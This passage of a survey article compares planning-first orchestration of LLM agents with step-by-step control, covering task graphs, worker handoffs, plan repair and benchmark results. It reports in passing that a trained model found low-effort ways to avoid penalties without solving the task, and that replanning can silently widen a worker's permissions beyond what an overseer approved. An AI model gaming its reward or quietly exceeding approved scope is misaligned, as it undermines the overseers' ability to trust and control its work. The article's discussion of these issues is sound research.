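All the models were much better at choosing tools than at connecting them, especially on hard requests. Imitation produced most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning raised the exact-match rate on hard requests by 2.4 percentage points and barely changed the score for arrows. It also made the 0.6-billion-parameter model unstable. Wei, Dong and colleagues link this instability to the model finding low-effort ways to avoid penalties without solving the task.

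The exact-match scores are low, but plans that differ from the references may still work. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference plans, yet it reproduced only 8.2% of the hard ones when tested. Many requests probably have several workable plans, and the trained models had the advantage of learning the references' style.

Wei, Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4o carry out the trained planner's graphs on StableToolBench, a test of completing tasks with tools. The system solved 59.8% of the tasks, compared with 48.2% for GPT-4 using ReAct and 70.3% for GPT-4 using a method that searches among alternative actions. It averaged 2.29 rounds of model calls per task, far fewer than the search method. The GPT-4 systems used a different model as well as different methods, so these comparisons cannot isolate the planner's benefit.

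*E³-Orch* trains the orchestrator without reference plans. It tries alternative decisions at the same point in a task and rewards the orchestrator for good results, low cost and well-formed, executable plans. The workers stay unchanged during training. This method rewards any plan that works, but what the orchestrator learns may depend on the workers it trained with.

### Passing information between workers

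Even a correct graph can produce poor results if the orchestrator divides it badly among the workers. OrchBench, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests this step separately. It gives a model a finished graph, a maximum number of workers and a limit on each worker's context size. The model assigns every subtask to a worker and decides which results to pass between workers and how much to shorten them.

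A simulator then calculates the outcome without running any workers. If one subtask depends on another and both have the same worker, that worker already has the result. If they have different workers and the model did not pass the result on, the simulator halves the quality of that input. A subtask's quality starts from the geometric mean of its inputs' qualities, so a subtask with two perfect inputs, one of which was not passed on, starts at √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71. The loss carries over to every subtask that depends on that one. Shortening text to fit a worker's context also reduces quality, especially for results marked as fragile.

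Ren and colleagues tested nine models. With 10 subtasks, the models omitted an average of 0 to 0.43 handoffs per graph. With 100 subtasks, the averages ranged from 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.70 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini. At 1,000 subtasks, Gemini still specified every handoff, while Claude Opus 4.8 specified only 44%, down from 98% at 500. Using more workers did not make up for these omissions. At 100 subtasks, the number of workers had almost no correlation with quality.

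Extra workers helped mainly when the material was too large for one context. With a limit of 16,000 tokens (the units of text that models process), average quality was 0.725 with several workers and 0.423 with one. At 128,000 tokens, the figures were 0.859 and 0.852. Splitting work too finely could reduce quality. On one paper-writing task with few independent parts, Claude Opus 4.8 used 62 workers and omitted no handoffs, but the simulator had to shorten stored text 93 times and quality fell to 0.206.

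Software could largely prevent forgotten handoffs, since the graph already shows which results each subtask needs. When Ren and colleagues had code fill in the missing handoffs at 100 subtasks, Doubao's quality rose from 0.443 to 0.663, close to Gemini's 0.697. An executor that passes results along every arrow also prevents the problem, although something still has to decide how much to shorten the results.

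The simulator's scores correlated at 0.816 with the quality of real runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That correlation is based on only six models, and it falls to 0.421 when Doubao is excluded. The simulated times and costs did not predict the real ones.

### Can language models plan?

The strongest objection to using a language model as the planner came from Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argued that language models can recall roughly how tasks are done, and that people mistake this for the ability to produce plans that work. They also doubted that a model could reliably check its own plans. They proposed that the model generate candidate plans and an external program check them. The program must be sound, meaning it never approves an invalid plan, and its criticisms can guide the model's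 next attempt.

Later language models can plan by themselves, despite earlier claims that they could not. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight areas, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and running lifts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 without tools, and the best classical planning program solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the valid plans had hundreds of steps.

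Familiar words explain only a small part of this success. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. It often recognised four of the eight areas from their structure, so it may have benefited from similar puzzles in its training data. In the four areas it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before. GPT-5 depended more on meaningful names, and its total fell from 205 to 152.

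Daneshi and colleagues gave the planning to a classical program partly because they considered language models weak at long plans. That reason is much weaker now, but classical programs still have other advantages. They often solve a task within seconds on a single processor, while language models need large clusters of specialised chips. They also produce only valid plans, whereas Corrêa and colleagues had to check every language-model plan with an external program, VAL, and discard the invalid ones. The proposal to pair a language model with a checker has therefore held up better than the claim that models are weak at long plans.

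VAL can check these plans because the tasks are written in PDDL, a formal language that defines the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions and effects of every action. Few requests to an agent system come with such a description, so a person or a model has to write one and can get it wrong. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked six models to translate goals written informally by video-game testers. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. In the remaining cases, a sound checker would compare the plan with the wrong goal and could approve a plan that doesn't achieve what the tester asked for.

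## How is the plan carried out and repaired?

Once the plan has passed its checks, the executor runs it by repeating a short loop:

```
While any node is unfinished:
  1. Find every node that has not started and whose
     prerequisites are all done.
  2. Copy the stored outputs it needs into its inputs, following
     the arrows. Start the workers for all such nodes at once.
  3. When a worker returns, store its output and evaluate it.
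  4. Choose what to do next:
       usable result              -> mark the node as done
       unusable, retries left     -> start the node again
       unusable, no retries left  -> replan the unfinished part
  5. Stop if the run has used up its time, money or replans.
```

Ordinary code can do all of this except the replanning and some of the evaluation. Code can check that a supplier report has the right format, but judging its quality usually takes a language model or a person.

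### Placeholders and parallel starts

In *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the planner writes every step in one reply, using placeholders such as #E1 so that later steps can refer to results that don't exist yet. Tools then carry out the steps, and a final model call (the "solver") reads the plan and results and writes the answer.

The main aim was to save tokens. Before every action, a ReAct agent rereads its instructions, its worked examples and everything that has happened so far. Suppose the fixed part of this text has B tokens and each step adds s more. Over k steps, the agent reads

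kB + s × k(k − 1)/2

tokens. ReWOO calls its main model only twice, so it reads about 2B + ks. If B is 1,000 and s is 200, ten steps take 19,000 tokens with ReAct and 4,000 with ReWOO. In tests with GPT-3.5 on six public sets of questions, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens on average, and its accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher.

ReWOO cannot replan. If a search for a person returns a page that doesn't give their age, the next step still tries to extract the age from that page. When Xu and colleagues made every tool reply "No evidence found", ReWOO's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 42.4% to 13.2%, and ReAct's fell from 40.8% to zero. ReWOO's remaining correct answers cannot have come from the tools, so the solver was presumably relying on what the model had learned in training. A user would have seen a completed plan and an answer whether or not the tools had worked.

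*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) describes LLMCompiler, a system that added the ability to start tasks in parallel and to replan. Its planner passes tasks to a simple queue while still writing the rest of the plan, which made runs up to 1.3 times as fast.

LLMCompiler was 1.8 times as fast as ReAct on questions that needed two independent searches and 3.7 times as fast on questions with eight independent parts. On a simulated shopping site, planning made it slower than ReAct (10.5 seconds compared with 6.0, using GPT-3.5), but it succeeded at 48% of the tasks, compared with 20% for ReAct.

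Its replanning was useful in the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. Each new round of attempts depends on which partial solutions from the previous round look promising, so the planner plans one round, gets back a shortlist and plans the next. With GPT-4, this solved about as many puzzles as a sequential version of the same search, but took 84 seconds per puzzle instead of 241.

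### What does a failure cost?

With unlimited workers, the supplier plan finishes at minute 14 if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the check of supplier Y returns an unusable report at minute 9 because the worker read last year's offer. The executor can repeat only that check, since the other two reports and the exchange rates are still good. The new check runs until minute 16, the comparison until 19 and the draft until 21. A full restart would finish at minute 23 and repeat all 19 minutes of work done so far.

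Now suppose that node 1 misread the requirements. All three checks used its output, so only the exchange rates survive.

| Fault | Found at minute | Nodes repeated | Finish | Work repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable check of Y | 9 | 3 | 21 | 7 minutes |
| Unusable check of Y | 9 | 1 to 5 (full restart) | 23 | 19 minutes |
| Unusable check of Y | 14 | 3, 6, 7 | 26 | 12 minutes |
| Misread requirements | 2 | 1 | 16 | 2 minutes |
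| Misread requirements | 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 23 | 18 minutes |

Early detection can matter more than the method of repair. If the executor discovers the misreading at minute 9, a selective repair saves one minute of work but finishes no sooner than a full restart. If the executor instead checks node 1 as soon as that node finishes, the whole run ends only two minutes late.

Retrying a task can also cause harm that these times don't measure. If the worker checking supplier Y has emailed the company to ask for a price, a retry may send a second email. Wei points out that ordinary scheduling theory assumes a task can safely run again, whereas an agent's actions may have side effects and a second attempt may give a different result. The executor therefore needs to check whether a node affects the outside world before retrying it.

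### Finding the fault and keeping good results

The node where a problem appears may not be the one that caused it. An odd comparison at node 6 could come from an error in the comparison itself, in the report on Y or in the requirements. In *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (2026), a language model reads the affected part of the graph and identifies the node that introduced the first error. The test used 50 graphs of 22 to 30 nodes each. The root cause was the planner in 30% of the failures and execution in the rest. The simulated repair set the chosen node's error to zero, so the test doesn't show whether a real worker would do better on a second attempt.

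Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GraSP*, look for faults by testing conditions before and after each node. GraSP builds its graphs from "skills", which are reusable procedures for common jobs, and it can repair a failed node in five ways:

- change the node's inputs
- insert a missing step before it
- replace its skill with another one
- change the arrows around it
- skip it if its purpose has already been met

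When a node's preconditions didn't hold, local repair succeeded 84.2% of the time, compared with 61.8% for replanning the whole task. But replanning the whole task instead of using local repair lowered average scores by only about 3 points out of 100, partly because 35% to 58% of runs succeeded without any repair.

If a local repair fails, GraSP replans the whole task, and if that also fails, it switches to ReAct. Local repair rescued a further 12% to 25% of runs, global replanning 5% to 8%, and ReAct 8% to 17%. Wei similarly proposes retrying first, then patching the plan locally, then replanning in full, so that a planner cannot keep writing new plans without making progress.

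Xia and colleagues estimate that a local repair involves about dʰ nodes, where d is the number of arrows leaving a typical node and h is how many arrows away the repair reaches. If both are 2, a repair involves four or five nodes, regardless of the plan's length. That is realistic for the bad check of supplier Y, but misread requirements affect five of the other six nodes in the supplier plan. The size limit restricts what a local repair may change, but an early mistake can spread much further.

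A plan can sometimes be repaired without replacing the affected node. *LOGIV* (2026), a system for robot tasks, keeps an action whose precondition has failed and adds steps to restore that condition. If a beam has lost its support, for example, the plan still includes placing the beam, but the robot restores the support first. The system then rebuilds the graph and keeps completed actions marked as complete.

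*Atomic Task Graph* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the plan's history to decide how much to repair. The planner starts with a coarse graph and repeatedly replaces each node with a smaller graph that has the same inputs and outputs, until every node is a single tool call. It saves each version of the graph. When several nodes fail, the system traces them back to the smallest earlier node they all came from. It repairs the failed nodes and anything that depends on them, and freezes the rest so their results can be reused.

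Suppose the planner had created the checks of Y and Z by expanding a node called "Check the suppliers", and both checks failed. Tracing the failures would lead back to that node, so the planner would replace the section under it and keep the exchange-rate part of the plan. The new section must fit the old one's inputs and outputs so that the rest of the plan can stay unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method, using the small model Mistral-7B, scored 55.7 out of 100 on a household text game, compared with 6.6 for ReAct. Removing the repair mechanism lowered the score by 7.7 points, so most of the advantage came from other parts of the design. One of these is a "thought experiment", in which the model looks for likely failures before acting. In a separate test, removing it lowered the score by 4.9 points.

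Freezing results is safe only if the checks on them are sound. If nobody notices that node 1 misread the requirements, the reports on X and Z will look finished and correct, and the executor will reuse them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that failures are hard to locate when observations are noisy or the cause lies many steps back.

### Replanning inside one subtask

Task-Decoupled Planning, the method in *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), keeps most replanning within a single subtask. It starts with a graph of subtasks that doesn't specify the actions for each one. When a subtask is ready, one model call writes a short plan for it, and further calls choose the actions one at a time. These calls receive the subtask's own history and the results of the subtasks it depends on, but not the history of unrelated subtasks.

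After every action, the orchestrator judges whether the subtask is complete, has failed or needs more steps. It also checks whether the subtask's plan still works, and is instructed to replan as little as possible. In one example, a user wants a five-day trip from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois. The flight search finds no return flight from Peoria on the planned date, so the system rewrites that subtask's plan to consider other transport, while the accommodation search continues as before.

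On HotpotQA, the method produced about 82% fewer output tokens than Plan-and-Act, which revises one plan for the whole task. On a set of simulated science experiments, it produced 70% to 75% fewer. These figures exclude input tokens, which could be substantial because the orchestrator evaluates every action, and they don't compare the method with ReAct.

Local repair can fail in travel planning, because a new route can break the budget or clash with the hotel dates. To address this, Li and colleagues have the orchestrator review the whole graph after each batch of subtasks, when it can reword, add or remove unfinished ones. But their method met every requirement in only one of 120 travel requests with DeepSeek-V3.2 and in none with GPT-4o. Plan-and-Act did so in one request with DeepSeek-V3.2 and three with GPT-4o. No method did well, and the numbers are too small to show which form of replanning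 is better for such tasks.

### Expanding the plan as results arrive

*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some repairs by waiting to plan the details of a task until the results that the task depends on have arrived. Its planner divides large tasks into smaller ones, as the hierarchical planners of the 1970s did, but uses a language model instead of hand-written methods. Each lowest-level task gets its own local coordinator, which can run up to three workers at once and send out more in response to their reports.

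One test question involved an author of a 1993 supplement to a role-playing game who later wrote a children's book. The planner first created a task to identify the supplement's authors. Once it had four names, it added a task to check which of them had published a children's book in 2015. A version that wrote the full plan in advance had to search separately for children's authors with role-playing credits and then compare the two lists. Both versions found the answer, but the one that added tasks as results came in used four tasks instead of five.

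If the plan cannot solve the problem, the planner may rebuild it once. It collects the evidence found so far and writes a new graph for the original request. The old findings inform the new plan, but they don't automatically count as completed subtasks.

Deng and colleagues compared this design with an "agent team", in which a main agent sends out workers in parallel without an explicit graph. Both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, this design was 89.73% accurate and the agent team 87.28%. On a set of chemistry questions, the scores were 73.44% and 68.75%. The largest gain was about 10 percentage points, on research tasks in physics.

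Further tests on 200 BrowseComp questions suggest that waiting to divide tasks contributed only part of this:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 92.0% |
| Whole plan written in advance | 90.5% |
| One worker per lowest-level task | 89.5% |
| No rebuilding | 89.5% |

Writing the whole plan in advance led to only three fewer correct answers out of 200. The planner had used earlier results to divide a later task in only 57 of these runs, so the change could do little harm in the others. Planning in advance also raised the median completion time from 25 to 30 minutes.

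The system rebuilt its plan in 35 runs, and 27 of those ended with a correct answer. The version without rebuilding gave only five fewer correct answers overall, so rebuilding can't be credited with all 27. In one clear success, the system failed to find a particular post on a music blog with its first plan. The new plan kept the candidate albums and the list of rejected posts and added another way to search, which led to the right song. The version without rebuilding named the wrong song.

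The planner works in batches, waiting for all current tasks to finish before it plans the next round. This would not delay the supplier plan as it stands. But if fetching the exchange rates took four minutes instead of one, the supplier checks could not start until minute 4, and the run would end at minute 16 instead of 14. An executor that started each task as soon as it was ready would avoid this delay.

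### Letting workers ask for changes

The repairs described so far begin when the orchestrator or its software detects a problem. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents POrchestra, a system in which workers can raise problems themselves. A worker can pause at any time and send the orchestrator its status, its request and supporting evidence. The orchestrator can then change the worker's task, background information, tools or step limit, or stop the worker. A worker that continues keeps its history, so it doesn't have to start again.

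Waiting for a worker to finish can delay a repair considerably. Suppose a fault occurs at a random moment during a run of H steps, and the worker reports it to the orchestrator only at the end. The chance that the report arrives within δ steps of the fault is at most δ/H. For the seven-minute check of supplier Y, the chance that it arrives within one minute is 1/7. If the worker detected the outdated offer at minute 4 and restarted with the right one, the supplier plan would end at minute 16 instead of 21.

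In one of the paper's examples, a worker had to find the 2020 population of Greenland as given on Wikipedia on 1 January 2021. It could search the web and read current pages, but these gave more recent figures, so it asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's page history, and the worker found the figure with its next action. The worker could have asked for help at any time, but it made 26 tool calls before doing so.

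Feng and colleagues tested the system on research questions, software repairs and GAIA2, a simulation in which emails and other events arrive while the agent works. Its success rate was on average 9.1% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best competing method. On GAIA2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.5%. On software repairs, the gain was only one percentage point with each of the three models tested.

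In another test, the researchers randomly took tools away from workers during a run. The system recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. It could also find problems by checking on workers every few steps, but frequent checks cost more and disrupted the work enough to lower overall success on GAIA2. Messages accounted for about 35% of the cost of the research questions and 9% of the cost on GAIA2. Total costs were still lower than those of the cheaper of two competing orchestrators, by 11% on the research questions and 36% on GAIA2, because the workers wasted less effort.

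The ability to change a worker's task mattered most. Removing it lowered success on GAIA2 by 10.2 percentage points, while removing the ability to change tools lowered it by 7.1. Evidence was the most important of the message's three parts. Without evidence, the orchestrator has little basis for judging whether a request is justified.

POrchestra delegates one subtask at a time and doesn't write a dependency graph. Its results support letting workers report problems, but they don't show how well this would work with many parallel workers, where one change might affect several others. We also can't use these results to rank POrchestra against Task-Decoupled Planning or HTN-Orchestrate, because the three papers used different tasks, models and comparison systems.

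### What does repair cost an overseer?

A simple retry leaves the plan unchanged, but every revision moves the system further from the plan the user first saw, sometimes in ways that are hard to notice. In the Illinois example, the graph can still show a subtask for finding flights while its worker looks into other transport. The orchestrator may also reword an unfinished subtask, so a node the user approved can keep its place in the graph but have different instructions.

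HTN-Orchestrate makes larger changes. A user who looks at the first graph sees only the tasks the planner has written so far, and a rebuild can replace all of them.

POrchestra can change what a worker is allowed to do. In one GAIA2 task, a worker started with permission to look up contacts, create calendar events, send emails and notify the user. When an email arrived from someone else, the worker asked whether it needed to act. The orchestrator gave it access to the inbox and told it to watch for a client's reply, then book a cab and message a group if the client confirmed. The user's original request included all these actions, but the worker's first assignment didn't, so an overseer who had checked only that assignment would not have expected the worker to read the inbox or book a cab.

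Good records make such changes easier to follow, and Wei's numbered plan versions would provide them. When a node fails, *KAIJU* (2026), a system for controlling how agents execute tasks, adds a replacement node linked to the original instead of rerunning it, so both the failure and the response remain visible.

A record of this kind helps an investigator after the event, but it doesn't let the user object beforehand. To allow that, the system would have to ask for approval again after a revision, which could interrupt the user often. In the 200 BrowseComp runs, Deng and colleagues' planner used earlier results to expand its plan 79 times and rebuilt it 35 times, so approving every change would have required 114 more decisions from the user.

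## When does planning first beat deciding step by step?

Even when one orchestrator is in charge throughout, it can make its decisions early or late. Planning early allows parallel work and gives a view of the whole task, while deciding later lets the orchestrator use what the workers have found. In the supplier example, an orchestrator that plans early sends out all three checks at once. One that waits to read the requirements might learn that only supplier X delivers to the right country, and skip checking the other two.

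Planning first is not always faster. Some step-by-step agents can make several tool calls in one turn, and *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) points out that many plan-first systems run their plans strictly in sequence.

### How long does a plan stay valid?

Suppose each step has a 95% chance of leaving the rest of the plan valid, independently of the other steps. The chance that an n-step plan never needs revision is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for 10 steps and 36% for 20.

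These odds matter less if the executor notices each problem and the planner rewrites only the unfinished part. Assuming that revisions don't lengthen the task, a 10-step plan breaks 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 times on average, so the planner writes an average of 1.5 plans, including the first. A step-by-step agent makes 10 decisions. Over 20 steps, the planner writes 2 plans on average, and the step-by-step agent makes 20 decisions.

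*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this probability. Its agent predicts the result of each action and compares the prediction with what happens. The two matched for 67% of the checked actions in text-based environments and 29% in environments with images. At those rates, a 10-step task would need about 4.3 plans in text-based environments and 8.1 in environments with images. Since a plan takes longer to write than a single decision, writing 8.1 plans would save little or no time over deciding step by step. These estimates probably overstate the number of plans needed, because the rest of a plan can sometimes still be used after a surprising result.

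### Can more information make an agent worse?

In principle, a step-by-step agent should be able to succeed at least as often as one that plans first, because it could write a full plan in its first thought and follow it regardless of the results. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) proves this for agents using the same model, provided the step-by-step agent has a large enough budget of steps. Planning first can therefore win only by saving time or money, or because real models make poor use of the freedom to change course.

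Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, found evidence of both in the most closely matched comparison so far. They gave four models about 3,000 questions to answer by querying databases or searching Wikipedia. Both methods used the same tools and worked examples, and the instructions differed only in whether they asked for the entire plan or one action at a time. Agents that planned ahead replanned only when a tool call failed.

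Accuracy was about the same in most cases, but the step-by-step agents typically read two to three times as many tokens. These are some of the results, including the largest differences in each direction:

| Questions | Model | Accuracy: plan first | Accuracy: step by step | Tokens read: plan first | Tokens read: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro (database) | GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
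| GrailQA (database) | GPT-5-mini | 80.4% | 78.2% | 11,224 | 25,665 |
| GraphQ (database) | Gemini 3 Flash | 74.9% | 57.7% | 16,021 | 55,958 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

The saving was greatest on KQA Pro, where a step-by-step agent had to reread the descriptions of all 27 tools before every call.

Otani and colleagues also tested whether complicated questions favour one method. For each question, they measured the longest chain of dependent calls it required and the average number of calls that could run in parallel. Accuracy fell as either number rose, usually by about the same amount for both methods. Making the tools stricter also affected both methods about equally for most models.

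Gemini 3 Flash did much worse on some datasets when it decided step by step, partly because it kept repeating failed calls. On HotpotQA, it repeated a call with the same inputs in 45.5% of tasks, compared with 5.9% when it planned ahead. When the search tool read only the top result, the figures rose to 66.9% and 13.9%. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing a new plan to the goal pushes the model to rethink its approach, whereas choosing only the next action makes it easy to try the same thing again.

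These questions were well defined, and a failed call was easy to detect because the tool returned no valid result. Otani and colleagues say that step-by-step control may still be better for exploratory tasks.

### Errors that do not announce themselves

Household tasks give less reliable signals. Zhu and colleagues compared agents that chose one action at a time with agents that planned up to five at a time and carried them all out. In one case, an agent planned to put a glass cup in an oven and then switch the oven on. The oven was closed, so the first action failed, but the agent still went on to the second.

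Batches were cheaper but lowered the scores. Zhu and colleagues recovered almost all of the loss by having the agent stop and write a new batch whenever a result differed from its prediction:

| Environment | One action at a time | Batch | Batch with checks | Cost of batch | Cost of batch with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household, text) | 88.8 | 83.6 | 88.6 | 57% | 65% |
| ScienceWorld (experiments, text) | 89.4 | 82.6 | 88.9 | 41% | 69% |
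| EB-Habitat (household, images) | 66.9 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 38% | 71% |

Scores are out of 100, and costs are price-weighted token use relative to choosing one action at a time. The checks don't apply to actions such as looking around, whose results the agent can't sensibly predict. After such an action, the agent discards the rest of the batch unless all that remains is more looking.

In tests with one model on each of the two text-based environments, checking predictions scored 3.7 and 5.2 points higher than replanning only after an explicit error message. Otani and colleagues' simpler rule probably worked because their tools made failures obvious.

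Good triggers can also make frequent replanning unnecessary. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) tested an agent that works alongside a partner. In one setting, the agent replanned only when the evidence contradicted its plan, which happened twice per episode, and earned an average reward of 1,533. Replanning every ten steps took 43 replans and earned 1,490. Letting a language model decide when to replan took 119 replans and earned 1,480.

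By contrast, *PilotRL* (2025) found that its small trained model was about 15% less successful in a simulated environment, and took more steps to finish, when it updated its plan every five steps instead of after every step. However, the method normally updates its plan after every step, so the slower schedule may have been at a disadvantage.

### The SAP study

The most detailed comparison involving many worker agents comes from the business-software company SAP. In *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee tested a graph planner and a ReAct orchestrator on 208 scenarios based on real business processes, such as introducing a new product or investigating a faulty machine. The scenarios contained 393 events and required 1,051 agent calls. In each scenario, the orchestrators had to find the right workers in a registry of fewer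 than 10 agents (95 scenarios), 20 to 80 agents (63) or 200 agents (50).

Each worker was simulated by a single language-model call with prepared answers, and it released information only if the request identified the right machine, order or customer. This let the researchers test the orchestrators without faults in real business systems affecting the results.

The graph planner first reads a short summary of every agent and selects the ones it might need. It then reads their full descriptions and writes the graph. After each worker replies, a model decides whether to continue, retry with a clearer request or interrupt the plan. The executor also pauses at a checkpoint after a set number of agent calls. At a checkpoint or interruption, the replanner decides whether to change the plan. If the change can be made with the current agents, the replanner edits the graph and keeps the completed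 work. If it needs different agents, the replanner searches the registry again and writes a new plan.

The ReAct orchestrator has one tool for listing the agents and another for calling them. It can call several at once, so it can still run some work in parallel. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all the reasoning for the ReAct orchestrator and the planning for the graph planner. The graph planner's executor used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge workers' replies.

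The main score was the percentage of expected facts that appeared in the final answer:

| Scenario | Under 10 agents: graph | Under 10 agents: ReAct | 200 agents: graph | 200 agents: ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (1–3 agents needed) | 91% | 96% | 36% | 54% |
| Parallel (4–8 independent calls) | 95% | 92% | 52% | 52% |
| Complex (5–10 agents, some dependent) | 87% | 74% | 73% | 82% |
| Failure (incomplete or ambiguous replies) | 94% | 98% | 32% | 59% |

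With 20 to 80 agents, the graph planner scored higher on all four types. With 200, it led on none.

The graph planner called fewer wrong agents at every size, and its requests were more often specific enough to get a full answer. With 200 agents, 73% of its requests were specific enough, compared with 57% for ReAct. However, it missed agents that it needed. In the failure scenarios with 200 agents, it called 28% of the expected agents on average, compared with 40% for ReAct.

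Dhanyamraju and colleagues suggest that repeated searches of a large registry explain this. Many of the 200 agents have similar descriptions, so the planner may choose badly. When the plan fails, the replanner may search the same list again and add new mistakes. ReAct commits to less at a time and can correct a poor choice with its next call. This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it. One possible test would be to give both systems the correct list of agents.

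Other differences could also explain the gap. The two systems searched for agents at different times and recovered from failures in different ways, and only the graph planner used a smaller model to judge replies. The scenarios also differed between registry sizes, so the lower scores with 200 agents may partly reflect harder tasks. With only 50 scenarios at that size, the 95% confidence intervals were wide. On failures, ReAct scored 59% ± 27 and the graph planner scored 32% ± 30. These intervals overlap, as do those for simple and complex scenarios.

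The score may also favour ReAct because it doesn't penalise false or irrelevant additions. An orchestrator that calls more of the wrong agents might include more such material in its answer.

The graph planner also used far more tokens than ReAct, about 40,000 per event compared with 9,000 in the smallest registry and 164,000 compared with 66,000 in the largest. Otani and colleagues found the reverse, probably because their system called a model less often. It made no model calls for planning between steps unless something failed, while SAP's executor used a model to write each request and evaluate each reply. Planning first saves tokens only if the system rarely revisits the plan while carrying it out.

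### Can a model choose the method for each task?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, tried to avoid using one fixed method for every task. They first compared six ways of using GPT-4o-mini, from answering directly to writing and executing a dependency graph. ReAct was best at writing code (89.9%), while the graph planner did best on HotpotQA and on writing stories that had to include the answers to several trivia questions. A linear plan was narrowly best on difficult mathematics. None of the methods used outside tools, so ReAct got no new information from the world as it worked, and the comparison barely tests the main advantage of deciding step by step.

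Their system then prompts a model to choose a method by considering whether the task has clear steps, whether it may need several attempts, and whether it involves gathering information or exploring different viewpoints. After the chosen method produces an answer, the model rates its confidence in it from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the system tries again, starting with a direct answer and then moving to more elaborate methods.

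On HotpotQA, this approach scored 65.3 with 1,640 tokens per question, while always using a graph scored 65.5 with 6,600. On stories with ten trivia questions, it scored 55.7, compared with 64.1 for the graph. About 85% of its final answers came from methods that use a single model call. The savings therefore came mostly from recognising when a task didn't need an orchestrated plan, rather than from choosing well between planning first and deciding step by step.

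Oota, Herrera and colleagues tested that second choice more directly in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), using tools and interactive tasks. They ran four kinds of planning on every task: a fixed plan, a plan revised after each step, an orchestrator with workers, and a search that carries out several candidate plans and keeps the best result. Search did best on household tasks, and the orchestrator with workers did best on software repairs, though the best method sometimes changed with the model.

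When the models chose which method to use, they did worse than the best single method in every combination of model and benchmark. Giving them worked examples of good choices raised success by 0.4 to 16 percentage points. For now, a developer who handles one kind of task would do better to test the methods on a sample and use the one that performs best.

### Conditions that favour each method

Early planning works best when the planner already has most of the information it needs. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, asked agents to reach a coin in a nine-room building without telling them how the rooms were connected. One kind of agent guessed the missing connections and planned the whole route, while the other relied only on connections it had seen. The two kinds of agent succeeded about equally often.

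Without any hints, guessing saved few model calls and led to many more failed moves. With accurate statistics about the layout, the guessing agents needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious ones, though they still made more failed moves. The cautious agents didn't receive the statistics, so some of the saving may come from the information rather than from planning early. The models also treated likely connections almost as facts, which would be risky if the statistics were wrong.

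Planning first also suits familiar, repeated work, where a person can write the plan. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), ReAct cost more than twice as much on average as hand-built fixed workflows with the same tools.

A plan made in advance needs to leave room for extra steps, however. In a very small pilot study, *VReAct* (2026) found that only 1 of 12 runs that followed a plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of 15 without one. The main problem was a limit of 12 steps, which the system divided among the subtasks. Four subtasks got three steps each, enough to search, read and finish but not to search again. An agent that decides step by step can use its whole allowance on whichever part turns out to be difficult.

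The evidence therefore favours planning first when the steps are predictable, some of them can run in parallel, and failures are easy to detect and undo. Step-by-step control is better when each result determines what to do next, when the orchestrator has to find its workers in a large and confusing registry, or when a wrong action would have serious consequences. Huang and colleagues give web browsing as an example of a task suited to planning first, since the agent can undo a wrong click, and a laboratory procedure as an example of one suited to step-by-step control.

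A system can also switch between planning first and deciding step by step. One of Huang and colleagues' agents planned the whole route at first and became cautious after a set number of failed attempts. It made fewer failed moves than the agent that always guessed, with nearly as few model calls.

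## How does central planning compare with agents that coordinate among themselves?

Decentralised systems do without an orchestrator, so their agents need other ways to divide the work and share results.

### How do agents coordinate without a centre?

The simplest way for agents to coordinate is to message one another. Three agents that receive the supplier request could agree to check one supplier each and then exchange reports. In multi-agent debate, a common design of this kind, every agent reads the others' output and revises its own answer, usually over several rounds.

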